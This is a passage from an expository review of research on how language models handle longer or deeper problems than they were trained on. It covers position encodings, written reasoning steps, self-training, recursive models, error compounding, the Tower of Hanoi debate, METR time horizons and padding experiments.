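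The results on programs were more encouraging. A model trained on programs of up to 16 lines handled longer ones well if the chain of assignments leading to the answer was no deeper than in training. The longer programs had more operations, and often more variables, so the model could handle some richer content when the reasoning depth was familiar.

Training the models to write out their steps did not solve the problem. For parity, they wrote the running result after each bit but still failed on longer strings. Anil and colleagues then padded the strings and the written steps with dummy symbols, so that the total length stayed constant and the relevant bit was always the same distance away. This helped, but large errors remained. On long strings, the models made mistakes even in early steps that they got right on short ones. The researchers concluded that the extra bits made it harder for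 the models to pick out the one they needed.

Worked examples in the prompt had a very different effect on parity, which the researchers rewrote as a story in which people either flip a coin or leave it alone. Given a few short stories with complete solutions, the largest LaMDA model, with 128 billion parameters, could without fine-tuning write solutions for up to 20 people with accuracy well above chance. Fine-tuning it on prompts that included such examples helped further. The same combination did little for the variable programs, which the model had handled poorly to begin with. This is probably because the examples helped it apply a skill from its original training to longer problems, but fine-tuning on short programs could not supply a skill it lacked.

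Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested written steps on the smaller transformers in their encoding comparison. They tried several formats, with training problems of up to length 8, and found a benefit only for addition. In the work from 2022 and 2023, written steps therefore helped with only some tasks.

### How finely to divide the steps

How far models generalise may depend partly on how complete the steps in their training solutions are. *Beyond In-Distribution Success* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained only on final answers with models trained on full solutions, using three tasks. The first asks for the longest increasing sequence that can be left after deleting numbers from a list. In 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, for example, the longest has three numbers, such as 3, 4, 5. The second asks how many ways there are to reach a position in steps of one, two or three when some positions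 are forbidden. In the third, the model must work out equations from the values of several variables, then apply them to new values.

| Task | Training | Test | Answers only: training sizes, then test | Full steps: training sizes, then test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing sequence | 4 and 16 numbers | 10 numbers | 97%, 14% | 99.5%, 75% |
| Counting paths | 20 and 40 positions | 30 positions | 83%, 21% | 100%, 81% |
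| Equations, version "21-43" | Fewer variables and equations | More of both | 39%, 2% | 100%, 96% |

In the first two rows, each test size lies between two training sizes, so they do not show generalisation to longer problems. They do show that direct prediction can fail badly even between training sizes. A model trained on lists of 4 and 16 numbers can apparently learn something that works for both but not for 10. Even with 10 million training examples, the models without written steps reached only about 30% at the new sizes on these two tasks. The paper's theory also assumes a test size between the training sizes. In that case, a written solution to a long training problem contains many of the same early steps as a solution to a medium-length test problem. This overlap does not help when the test problem is longer than any in training.

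The equation task is better evidence about richness. Its label, 21-43, appears to mean that training used two variables and one equation, and the test used four variables and three equations. If so, full steps kept accuracy high despite the added variables and equations. The solutions presumably became longer too, so the experiment doesn't isolate richness. It also started from Phi-3.5-mini, a pretrained Microsoft model that may have already learned a good deal about equations.

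Wang and colleagues trained models on solutions with steps deleted at random, keeping 30%, 50%, 70% or all of the steps. Models trained on more complete solutions performed better at the new sizes, and keeping only 30% or 50% was particularly harmful. This doesn't quite compare fine steps with coarse ones, because a solution with random gaps is harder to imitate than one that consistently takes larger steps. The model can't predict which step will be missing.

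Repeating the relevant conditions before each step also helped. On the 21-43 task, accuracy on the larger problems was 95% when the solutions repeated them and 13% when they didn't. But without the repetition, the model reached only 44% at the training sizes, so most of the difference came from how well it learned the task at those sizes. Full solutions with repeated conditions are also longer, so they take more work to write.

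### Practice on longer, related tasks

A model may not need long examples of a task if it trains on long examples of a similar task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with rotary position embeddings on two or three tasks at once, using longer examples for the helper tasks than for the main task.

| Main task, with training limit | Helper tasks, with training limit |
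|---|---|
| Reversed addition, 16 digits | Column sums without carrying, and marking the carries, 32 digits |
| Reversed addition, 16 digits | Reversed subtraction, 32 digits |
| Copying a string, 16 characters | Finding the character that follows a given piece of the string, 32 characters |
| Reversing a string and switching its capitals, 16 characters | Each operation separately, 32 characters |
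| Exploring a maze with backtracking, 32 places | Finding the shortest path in a maze, 64 places |

Models trained only on a main task did not generalise much past its training lengths, but those also trained on its helper task often handled the main task at the helper's lengths. Long examples alone were not enough. Training on reversing long strings did not help with copying, and addition did not benefit from a task with the same format that only required copying the first number. The networks that generalised tended to use the same attention heads for both tasks, which suggests that they had learned a shared method.

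However, transfer was unreliable. For each combination, Cai and colleagues trained five networks on the same data with different starting weights, and some failed to generalise. Accuracy on longer sums also fluctuated during training. In the addition experiments, transfer worked best when the training limits of the main and helper tasks were within a factor of two of each other. With a larger gap, the network may learn to use length to identify the task.

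Training on ordinary text seems to provide some of the same benefit. The researchers took versions of SmolLM, a small language model, from different points in its original training and fine-tuned each on short examples. The later versions could then handle longer problems in both reversed addition and maze solving. SmolLM had scored almost zero on reversed addition before fine-tuning, and the maze format was new to it, so it hadn't already learned these tasks.

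The larger mazes were richer in one respect, since they had more places as well as longer descriptions. But the network had already trained on mazes of that size when finding shortest paths. The experiment shows that the network could apply a second procedure to mazes of a familiar size, but not whether it could handle mazes richer than any it had seen. Cai and colleagues suggest that transfer could extend to more complex tasks, but they did not test this.

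Yi Hu and colleagues developed a broader version of this idea in *Beyond Single-Task* (NeurIPS 2025). They gave language models explicit rules and trained them to follow the rules step by step on tasks from arithmetic, code execution and logic. The dataset had 86 tasks, some reserved for testing. After this rule-following stage, which did not include addition, a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on sums of one to five digits and scored 95% on sums of 30 digits. This is a fairly loose test, since the model's original training data probably included long sums. The result also shows the model repeating a known rule more times, which is easier than combining more rules.

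### Learning from its own answers

A model that can add numbers of up to 16 digits can often add 17-digit numbers too. Lee and colleagues used this to generate longer training examples. In each round, the model answered 50,000 problems one digit longer than before, then trained on its own answers without being given the correct ones. A small transformer without positional encoding went from 16-digit to 100-digit reversed addition with almost perfect accuracy, and from copying 10 digits to copying more than 120.

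The danger is that the model also learns to repeat its mistakes and then gives worse answers in the next round. This happened quickly with sums in the ordinary digit order. Many of the wrong answers were too short, so the researchers discarded any that were clearly shorter than the longest in the same batch. With this filter, a model that started with sums of up to 10 digits kept its accuracy above 98% on sums of up to 70 digits.

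Multiplication required a stricter check. Lee and colleagues trained five models in parallel and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed this vote were correct. With both filters and written steps, the models went from five-digit to nine-digit multiplication in 31 rounds. With a better schedule, they reached ten digits in 19 rounds.

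By the end, the models had trained on long problems. The method turns one large jump in length into many small ones, and it works only while the model gets most problems at the next length right or can recognise its errors. Agreement between models is a weak safeguard if they all make the same mistake. For mazes, a simple program provides a better safeguard by checking that a path uses real connections, reaches the goal and never visits a place twice. The mazes in these experiments have no loops, so only one path passes these checks.

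The maze experiments also come closest to testing this remedy on length and richness separately. In one, every maze had 30 places, and the researchers lengthened the paths over successive rounds, starting from training paths of up to nine moves. In the other, the path always had nine moves, and the maze grew by three places per round from a starting limit of 30. Without filtering, performance collapsed as paths got longer and declined more gradually as mazes grew. Models got much further in both experiments when they were trained only on answers that three models agreed on.

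The larger mazes are good evidence that the method can help with richer problems, because they contained more places and connections while the answer stayed the same length. However, the model also had to read a description of every place, which made the input longer, so the improvement was partly in handling longer input.

Success on the longer paths is less clear evidence than it looks, because the mazes became less rich in one way as the solutions got longer, with fewer places where the model could take a wrong turning. A path of nine moves passes through 10 of the 30 places and leaves 20 for wrong turnings, while a path of 29 moves passes through all 30. The reported successes include paths of up to about 30 moves, but the longest were in mazes with almost no choices to make.

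### Networks that repeat a computation

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can repeat a step more times for a longer input without writing the steps out. For parity, each pass could update the result with one more bit, so a string twice as long would need twice as many passes. In 2024 Ying Fan and colleagues found that such loops greatly improved performance on longer inputs for parity, copying and addition. Their parity network trained on strings of at most 20 bits and could handle strings more than twice as long in the test.

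This design suits tasks where one operation repeats, but training requires the number of repetitions for each problem. At test time, the network also needs a way to determine when to stop. More passes allow extra steps, but they don't necessarily help the network distinguish more entities or choose between new rules. Fan and colleagues mainly tested the design on longer versions of the same algorithms.

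Recursive models repeat a computation differently, solving each subproblem in a separate context and passing only its answer back. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), where every result keeps only its last digit, the model computes in one context that double(2) is 4, and in another that the square of 4 ends in 6. The context for the final addition contains the 6 but none of the work behind it.

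The table gives the length-split results from *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026), where the training limit was 595 tokens. Both networks had six layers and were at least 99.6% accurate up to that limit.

| Length of the full record, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
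| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 2.5 to 3 times | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Overlong subproblems explain only part of the recursive model's decline on the longest records. Its training contexts never exceeded 115 tokens. When the researchers removed the test problems with longer contexts, accuracy in the last row rose from 76.4% to 85.0%.

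The model still gets 15% of the remaining problems wrong, perhaps because a longer record gives it more chances to make a mistake. In the paper's worked example, the model generates a 100-token record in 11 separate stretches. At that rate, a 3,000-token record would take about 330 stretches, and one fatal error in every 2,000 stretches would lower accuracy to 85%.

The recursive model stayed accurate in the separate test of recursion depth, where the maximum depth was more than twice that in training. Every context in that test had a length within the training range, so the model had to work through more levels but no unusually long subproblems.

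Recursion's advantage over a chain of thought is probably smaller in general than the table suggests. Both networks used learned absolute positions, which put the chain-of-thought network at a disadvantage once a record passed the training limit. The recursive network restarts its position numbering in each context, so it mostly used positions it had seen in training. A chain-of-thought network with a different position encoding might have done considerably better.

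Further experiments suggest that positions were only part of the explanation. The researchers built training problems in which a clue in the full record gave away the answer, such as a value from an early subproblem that always equalled the final result. They then removed this link from the test problems without deliberately making them longer. Across six versions, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and its answers matched the misleading clue in 70% to 99% of cases. The recursive model, which could not see the clue, scored between 86% and 99.7%.

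Hiding finished work can therefore stop a model from learning some shortcuts, provided that each subproblem can be solved without the rest. It is less clear whether this helps with richer content. All the expressions used the same small library of functions, so the tests contained longer and deeper combinations but no new rules. If a problem required the model to consider more facts together, they would all have to be in one context, and the recursive model lost accuracy when its contexts were longer than in training.

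## Do long chains of reasoning fail through small slips or through harder steps?

Rare slips can make a model fail at a long chain of reasoning even if no step is difficult, as may have happened on the recursive model's longest records. Suppose that a single mistake is enough to ruin the answer. If each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the other steps, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to a success rate s and taking logarithms gives the number of steps at which the model succeeds that often:

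$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which half of attempts succeed | Steps at which 80% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% removes nine mistakes in ten, so the model can complete chains ten times as long, though the improvement would look small on a test of single steps.

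In practice, steps are rarely independent. The exact probability of a faultless chain is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where pᵢ is the chance of getting step i right after getting every earlier step right. If these chances stay the same however long the problem is, the model fails on long problems through small slips, which have more opportunities to occur. If the chances fall as problems get longer, the steps of longer problems are harder for the model, perhaps because it has more to keep track of. Accuracy declines with length either way, so researchers have to look at individual steps to tell the two cases apart.

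Mistakes can also cluster in some problems, which makes pⁿ too low. Suppose a model misunderstands half of all problems and gets every step of those wrong, but makes no mistakes on the rest. Its average accuracy per step is 50%, so by pⁿ it should complete ten steps about once in a thousand attempts. It actually completes them half the time, and would do just as well with a thousand steps. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes will also do better than pⁿ predicts. But extra steps can also make an existing error grow. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) shows this for a simple model that had too little variety in its training.

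### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

A model can fail on a long task because it can't work out what to do, or because it slips while doing it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested only the second possibility by giving the model the plan and the knowledge it needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If the first two words are "apple" (14) and "river" (−30), the total goes from 0 to 14 to −16.

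The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect in the first turn. Larger models lasted longer, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that failure rate until turn 69.

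The first turn is easier than the rest, though, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to copy a number. Later totals also tend to have more digits. Some of the early failures may come from slightly harder steps, even though the task was designed to make every step equally easy.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which the researchers attribute to the longer context. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect, so neither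 the longer context nor the larger totals reduced their accuracy much.

However, even these large models became less accurate when the history contained more errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and after a record full of mistakes, another mistake is likely.

Self-conditioning means that the steps aren't independent, but it can't explain a model's first mistake. If a task requires every step to be right, the attempt fails at that first mistake, whether or not it leads to more. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where the model could still recover, for example by correcting a faulty line in a computer program.

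Thinking before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting earlier turns from the context also helped models that did not think, much as recursive models benefit from keeping finished work out of the context. Telling a model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem.

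Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. In another experiment, the researchers gave all the words at once and measured the longest list a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, a version of V3 trained to reason, could handle over 100. The table gives results for four other reasoning models. The last column shows how rare mistakes would have to be if they were independent and the models never corrected them.

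| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied steps per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 540 |

All these models date from 2025. Their scores reflect solution length more than reasoning depth, because even a long sum can be done in a few sequential steps. A solver could add 2,176 numbers in 12 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the single-turn task allows this in principle and suggest using tasks whose steps must happen in order.

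### Two puzzles and a dispute

The same question was at the centre of a public argument about reasoning models in 2025. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third. The player moves one disk at a time and can't put a disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution. Choosing each move is easy, however. The player alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cycle and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

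River Crossing has short solutions but harder choices. Several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With three pairs and a boat for two people, the solution takes 11 trips. There are 21 ways to load the boat for the first trip, and 9 of them obey the rule. Some of those 9 make no progress, since an actor who crosses alone can only row back.

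*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested early reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on these puzzles and two others. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. On all four puzzles, accuracy eventually fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs. With ten disks, it typically made about 100 correct moves before its first mistake, compared with about four in River Crossing.

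A single rate of slips can't explain both results, because a model that rarely errs in 31 moves should rarely err in 11. The moves in River Crossing must have been harder for it. Shojaee and colleagues give a different reason, that larger River Crossing puzzles are probably rare on the web and so in the training data. They point out that an 11-move solution leaves far fewer possible sequences to search than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi solution. But a solver who knows the Tower of Hanoi rule doesn't have to search, so this comparison doesn't show that River Crossing is easier. Harder moves and rare training examples could both explain the failures, and this test is too loose to separate them.

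### Did the Tower of Hanoi results show a failure of reasoning?

Critics objected that the models might have reached their output limit. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, estimated that each move takes about ten tokens. At that rate, a list of moves for 12 disks needs about 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit of 64,000, but a list for 13 disks does not. An earlier version assumed that models rewrite the whole list at each step, which would have exhausted the limit at seven disks, but other commenters pointed out that models don't do this.

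The token limit can't explain the main result, because the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves needs only about 1,300 to 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts this but argues that models sometimes cut their answers short before reaching the limit. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually came long before the end, such as around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

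The position of these mistakes suggests that small, independent slips weren't the whole problem. If slips were independent and half of a model's attempts failed by move 40, its accuracy would be about 98.3% per move, and it would complete the 31 moves for five disks only 58% of the time. But Claude was close to perfect with five disks. It also made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. Its accuracy per move seems to depend on the size of the puzzle, although the rule for choosing a move is always the same. Perhaps the extra disks made it harder to keep track of the pegs.

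Another objection was that models choose their tokens partly at random, so even a small chance of a bad choice adds up over a long list. Shojaee and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1 by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. The model then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% when its choices were partly random. Random choices were therefore not the main cause of the failures. But the test doesn't rule out compounding errors in general, since the most probable token can still sometimes be wrong.

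Lawsen correctly pointed out that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, so the models had scored zero on impossible problems. Shojaee and colleagues restricted the revised analysis to smaller puzzles. Their central comparison still holds because the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and puzzles with three to five pairs can be solved.

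Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, although a full list would have had 32,767 moves. There were few trials, and programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks and online. The result shows that the models could write down the method, but not that they could follow it for thousands of moves. It also doesn't test length, because the same program solves the puzzle with three disks or 15.

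Not knowing the method doesn't seem to have caused the failures in the original test either. When Shojaee and colleagues put the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt, models failed at about the same number of disks as before. The same happened with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a limit on reasoning, since following instructions should be easier than finding a solution. Sinha and colleagues see the Tower of Hanoi failures as errors of execution, because the models followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. The two groups partly disagree about whether careful execution counts as reasoning. This disagreement matters less for River Crossing, where the models went wrong almost immediately and showed no comparable sign of having a plan.

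Models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The pattern was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Using fewer tokens on a harder problem may by itself lower a model's accuracy per step, so the pattern fits neither a constant error rate per step nor a simple shortage of tokens.

Lawsen's test with programs included newer models than the main experiments did, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, but these newer models did not have to list the moves. The puzzle sizes at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 failed are therefore a poor guide to where a model from late 2026 would fail.

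### When writing a proof makes things worse

Writing out steps gives a model more chances to make a mistake, but leaving them out means it has to do more at once. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) measured this trade-off in *Boule or Baguette?* using PITA, a dataset of over 23 million statements in propositional logic. A model has to decide whether a statement is always true. "If p, then p" is true whatever p stands for, while "if p, then q" is false when p is true and q isn't, so PITA labels it false. Each statement comes with a proof written for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

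Tong and colleagues define the depth of a task as the number of distinct states a proof goes through before reaching a verdict. This count includes dead ends where the proof search has to backtrack, so their depth is closer to solution length than to reasoning depth. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size in a family, ignoring differences in variable names. It differs from richness, which is how much a single problem contains, so a family of simple problems can still be broad.

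The dataset has four parts, called splits. The researchers describe a "boule" as broad and shallow and a "baguette" as narrow and deep.

| Split | Statements | Shape | More accurate on longer proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | Any combination of "and", "or" and "if … then" | Broadest, fairly shallow | Usually models that wrote proofs |
| IMPLY | Only "if … then" | Broad, fairly shallow | Usually models that wrote proofs |
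| OR | Whether a given statement appears among several joined by "or" | Narrowest | Direct prediction |
| PHP | Whether pigeons can each have their own hole when each may use only some holes | Deepest, fairly narrow | Direct prediction, by up to 50 points |

For each split, the researchers fine-tuned pretrained models from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested them on statements with longer proofs. They trained one version of each model to write the proof before its verdict and another to give only the verdict. The 50-point gap on the PHP split occurred with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the largest they had the resources to train there.

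On broad splits, writing proofs probably helped because it gave the model a method that applied to unfamiliar statements. A model that answers directly can do well in training by relying on superficial patterns, which are less likely to hold when the statements vary more. On the OR split, direct prediction only requires checking whether one statement appears in a list. Pretrained models can often do something similar in a single step, as Altabaa and colleagues found with single symbols.

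On deep splits, models that wrote proofs failed mainly because they often did not finish them. They generally made fewer wrong true-or-false judgements than models that answered directly, but an unfinished proof has no verdict and counts as a failure. Failing to finish is different from making a slip in a step or reaching a step that is too hard. Training stopped at the median length, so the models had never practised finishing proofs as long as those in the test.

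The accuracy scores don't measure proof quality, because a model could reach the right verdict through an invalid proof. The share of true statements also differed between training and test, so blind guessing sometimes scored well below 50%. And the median differs from split to split, so "longer than in training" means many more steps for the PHP split than for the shallower ones. The experiment can't show the effect of changing only breadth while keeping proof length the same.

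Tong and colleagues therefore varied the two separately in a much simpler task. They arranged symbols in B separate chains of D symbols each and trained a one-layer transformer to predict whether one symbol leads to another. The two symbols were at most a fixed distance apart in training and further apart in the test. With 30 symbols per chain, the test accuracy of a model that answered directly fell roughly in proportion to 1/B² as they added chains. A model that first listed a whole chain stayed accurate.

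Longer chains had the opposite effect. When the chains doubled in length, a network that answered directly had to be about twice as wide to keep high accuracy on the training examples, while one that listed the chain had to be about four times as wide. The longer list spread the network's attention over more symbols, which diluted the useful signal.

This supports the idea that breadth and depth can have opposite effects, but the task hardly requires a chain of reasoning. Whenever the correct answer was "no", the two symbols came from different chains, so the network could answer by recognising which symbols were in the same chain, without working out their order. The researchers also warn that the main failures in PITA and in this task may have different causes, since the small network didn't have to write the list and so couldn't get stuck partway through.

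The PITA models learned to imitate fixed proofs. Most reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning, which can reward shorter or more reliable ways of reaching an answer, so writing out their reasoning might not make them worse on deep problems. PITA's true-or-false format also favours direct prediction, because a model has only two answers to choose between.

### Tasks measured in human working time

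Since these experiments, models have become able to complete much longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this with a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

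This growth doesn't require large improvements in accuracy per step. Sinha and colleagues made the same point with the compounding formula when horizons were doubling only every seven months. If each minute of human work were one step, a model would need 98.9% accuracy per step to have a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, and 99.96% to have the same chance on a 27-hour task. The difference is about one percentage point, but it reduces the error rate per step by a factor of about 27.

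The number of steps or tokens in a minute of human work varies. A programmer might spend three hours searching for a bug and then fix it by changing one character, or spend the same time writing fifty simple web forms. Writing the forms takes far more tokens, though finding the bug may require a much better idea. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes a person 17 minutes at one move per second, and someone new to River Crossing could easily spend that long finding its 11 moves, so both would count as 17-minute tasks.

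The time a task takes people isn't a steady measure of its difficulty for models either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that took 2 minutes. Outside this range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty therefore rose much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in time. If every minute carried the same risk of a slip, difficulty should have risen by about the same amount in both cases.

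The human times are also uncertain, especially for long tasks. For the January 2026 version of the test, METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The speed of growth therefore seems more reliable than the exact number of hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

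The growth is not direct evidence of length generalisation, because companies can train newer models on longer tasks. It also comes mainly from tasks that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two METR tests of judgement in which models did much worse. In one, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and in the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument can take far fewer steps than a day of programming, so making fewer slips would probably not close that gap.

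## Does extra text alone make a solvable problem harder?

Researchers can isolate the effect of input length by adding irrelevant text, called padding, to problems without changing anything else. If accuracy falls over many such problems, the padding must be responsible. The padding should neither contradict the problem nor help solve it, and the model should solve most of the problems without padding, since otherwise accuracy has little room to fall.

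How to interpret a failure depends on the padded problem's total length. If it is longer than any sequence in the model's training, unfamiliar positions may have caused the failure, as they did when LLaMA's performance collapsed past 2,048 tokens. If the model was trained on sequences that long, the failure shows that it uses long text poorly, not that it fails to generalise to new lengths. Most padding experiments stay within the developer's advertised context window, so they mainly test texts of a familiar length. But outsiders rarely know how much of the training used such long sequences.

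### Early experiments

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, wrote true-or-false questions that each depended on two facts. For example, the text might say that Ann is younger than Bea and that Bea is younger than Carl, and ask whether Ann is younger than Carl. They scattered the facts through irrelevant text of up to 3,000 tokens, far below the models' input limits. Average accuracy across five models fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing would score 50%, so the models lost more than half their advantage over guessing.

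Having to search for the facts explains only part of the drop in accuracy. In one version, the padding was more copies of the two relevant paragraphs, so there was nothing to search for. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy than with irrelevant text, but every model still got worse as the input grew. The errors also went beyond mistakes in reasoning. With longer inputs, some models more often replied that the text didn't contain enough information, or gave an answer before the steps meant to lead to it.

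*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on 13 tasks, with inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. All the models supposedly supported at least 32,000 tokens, but at that length only half met the paper's standard for satisfactory performance, which was to beat the score of Llama 2 7B, a small older model, at 4,000 tokens. RULER doesn't isolate length as well as the true-or-false questions do. In one task, the model has to find the ten most common words in a list, and longer lists contain more of the other words, so the model has more to count as well as more to read.

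### Failing problems that the model can recite

A model might fail on a padded problem because it can't find the relevant text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the facts at the start of the input, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between. In a separate test, they asked the model to copy out the facts and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure.

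The four tasks were adding three variables from a list of 50, solving GSM8K word problems with some of the reasoning supplied, answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and solving short programming problems from HumanEval. With 30,000 tokens of essays added, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 97% of the MMLU questions, the same as without them, but its accuracy fell from 63% to 39% (guessing would score 25%). Mistral 7B could recite 99% of the variable problems but solved only 2%, down from 68%, so there were at least 97% that it could recite but not solve.

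Recitation wasn't always this accurate, and Mistral's score for reciting MMLU questions fell from 97% to 69%. The check also shows only that a model can find the text when told to copy it. The model may not find the same text properly while solving the problem.

Du and colleagues ran further tests that removed more of the possible distractions. In one, they replaced the essays with blank space. In another, they masked the padding so that the model couldn't attend to it, but the facts and the question stayed just as far apart. They also tried putting the blank space first, so that the facts came right before the question. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost with 30,000 tokens of padding.

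| Model and task | Essays | Blank space | Masked padding | Blank space first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, adding variables | 85 | 48 | 50 | 20 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 12 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama, MMLU | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 48 | 32 | 50 | 18 |
| Mistral, adding variables | 66 | 28 | 34 | 17 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 34 | 30 | 15 | 8 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 20 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 35 | 11 | 8 | 10 |

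Du and colleagues conclude that the length of the input alone does harm, even without any distraction. But length here includes at least two things, the distance between the facts and the question and the extra tokens the model can attend to, and each test removes only one of them. Masked tokens can't draw attention away from the facts, but they still leave the question 30,000 positions away. Putting blank space before the facts and the question removes this distance, but the model can then attend to the blank space. With the rotary encoding that Llama and Mistral use, only the distances between tokens matter, so masked padding placed before the whole problem should make almost no difference. If that is right, length harms these models through the distance it creates or the extra tokens they can attend to, and not by itself.

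The larger commercial models were much less affected. Du and colleagues tested them with blank space between the facts and the question. The next table gives the models' accuracy with no blank space and with 30,000 tokens of it.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 100%, 100% | Unclear | 100%, 100% |
| GSM8K | 88%, 81% | 95%, 89% | 83%, 89% |
| MMLU | 82%, 81% | 82%, 15% | 82%, 78% |
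| HumanEval | 68%, 65% | 90%, 85% | 86%, 84% |

Gemini improved on GSM8K, and did better still, at 92%, with 15,000 tokens of padding. Claude's 15% on MMLU is well below what guessing would give, so its collapse there seems to have a cause other than bad reasoning. Perhaps it often failed to name an option in the required format. Claude's published scores for adding variables are identical to its HumanEval scores at every length, probably because of a copying error.

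All these models date from 2024 or earlier, except possibly Claude, which is listed as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) in the paper's text but as Claude 3.5 in its results table. None of the results come from the long-reasoning models that have since become standard.

### Copying out the facts first

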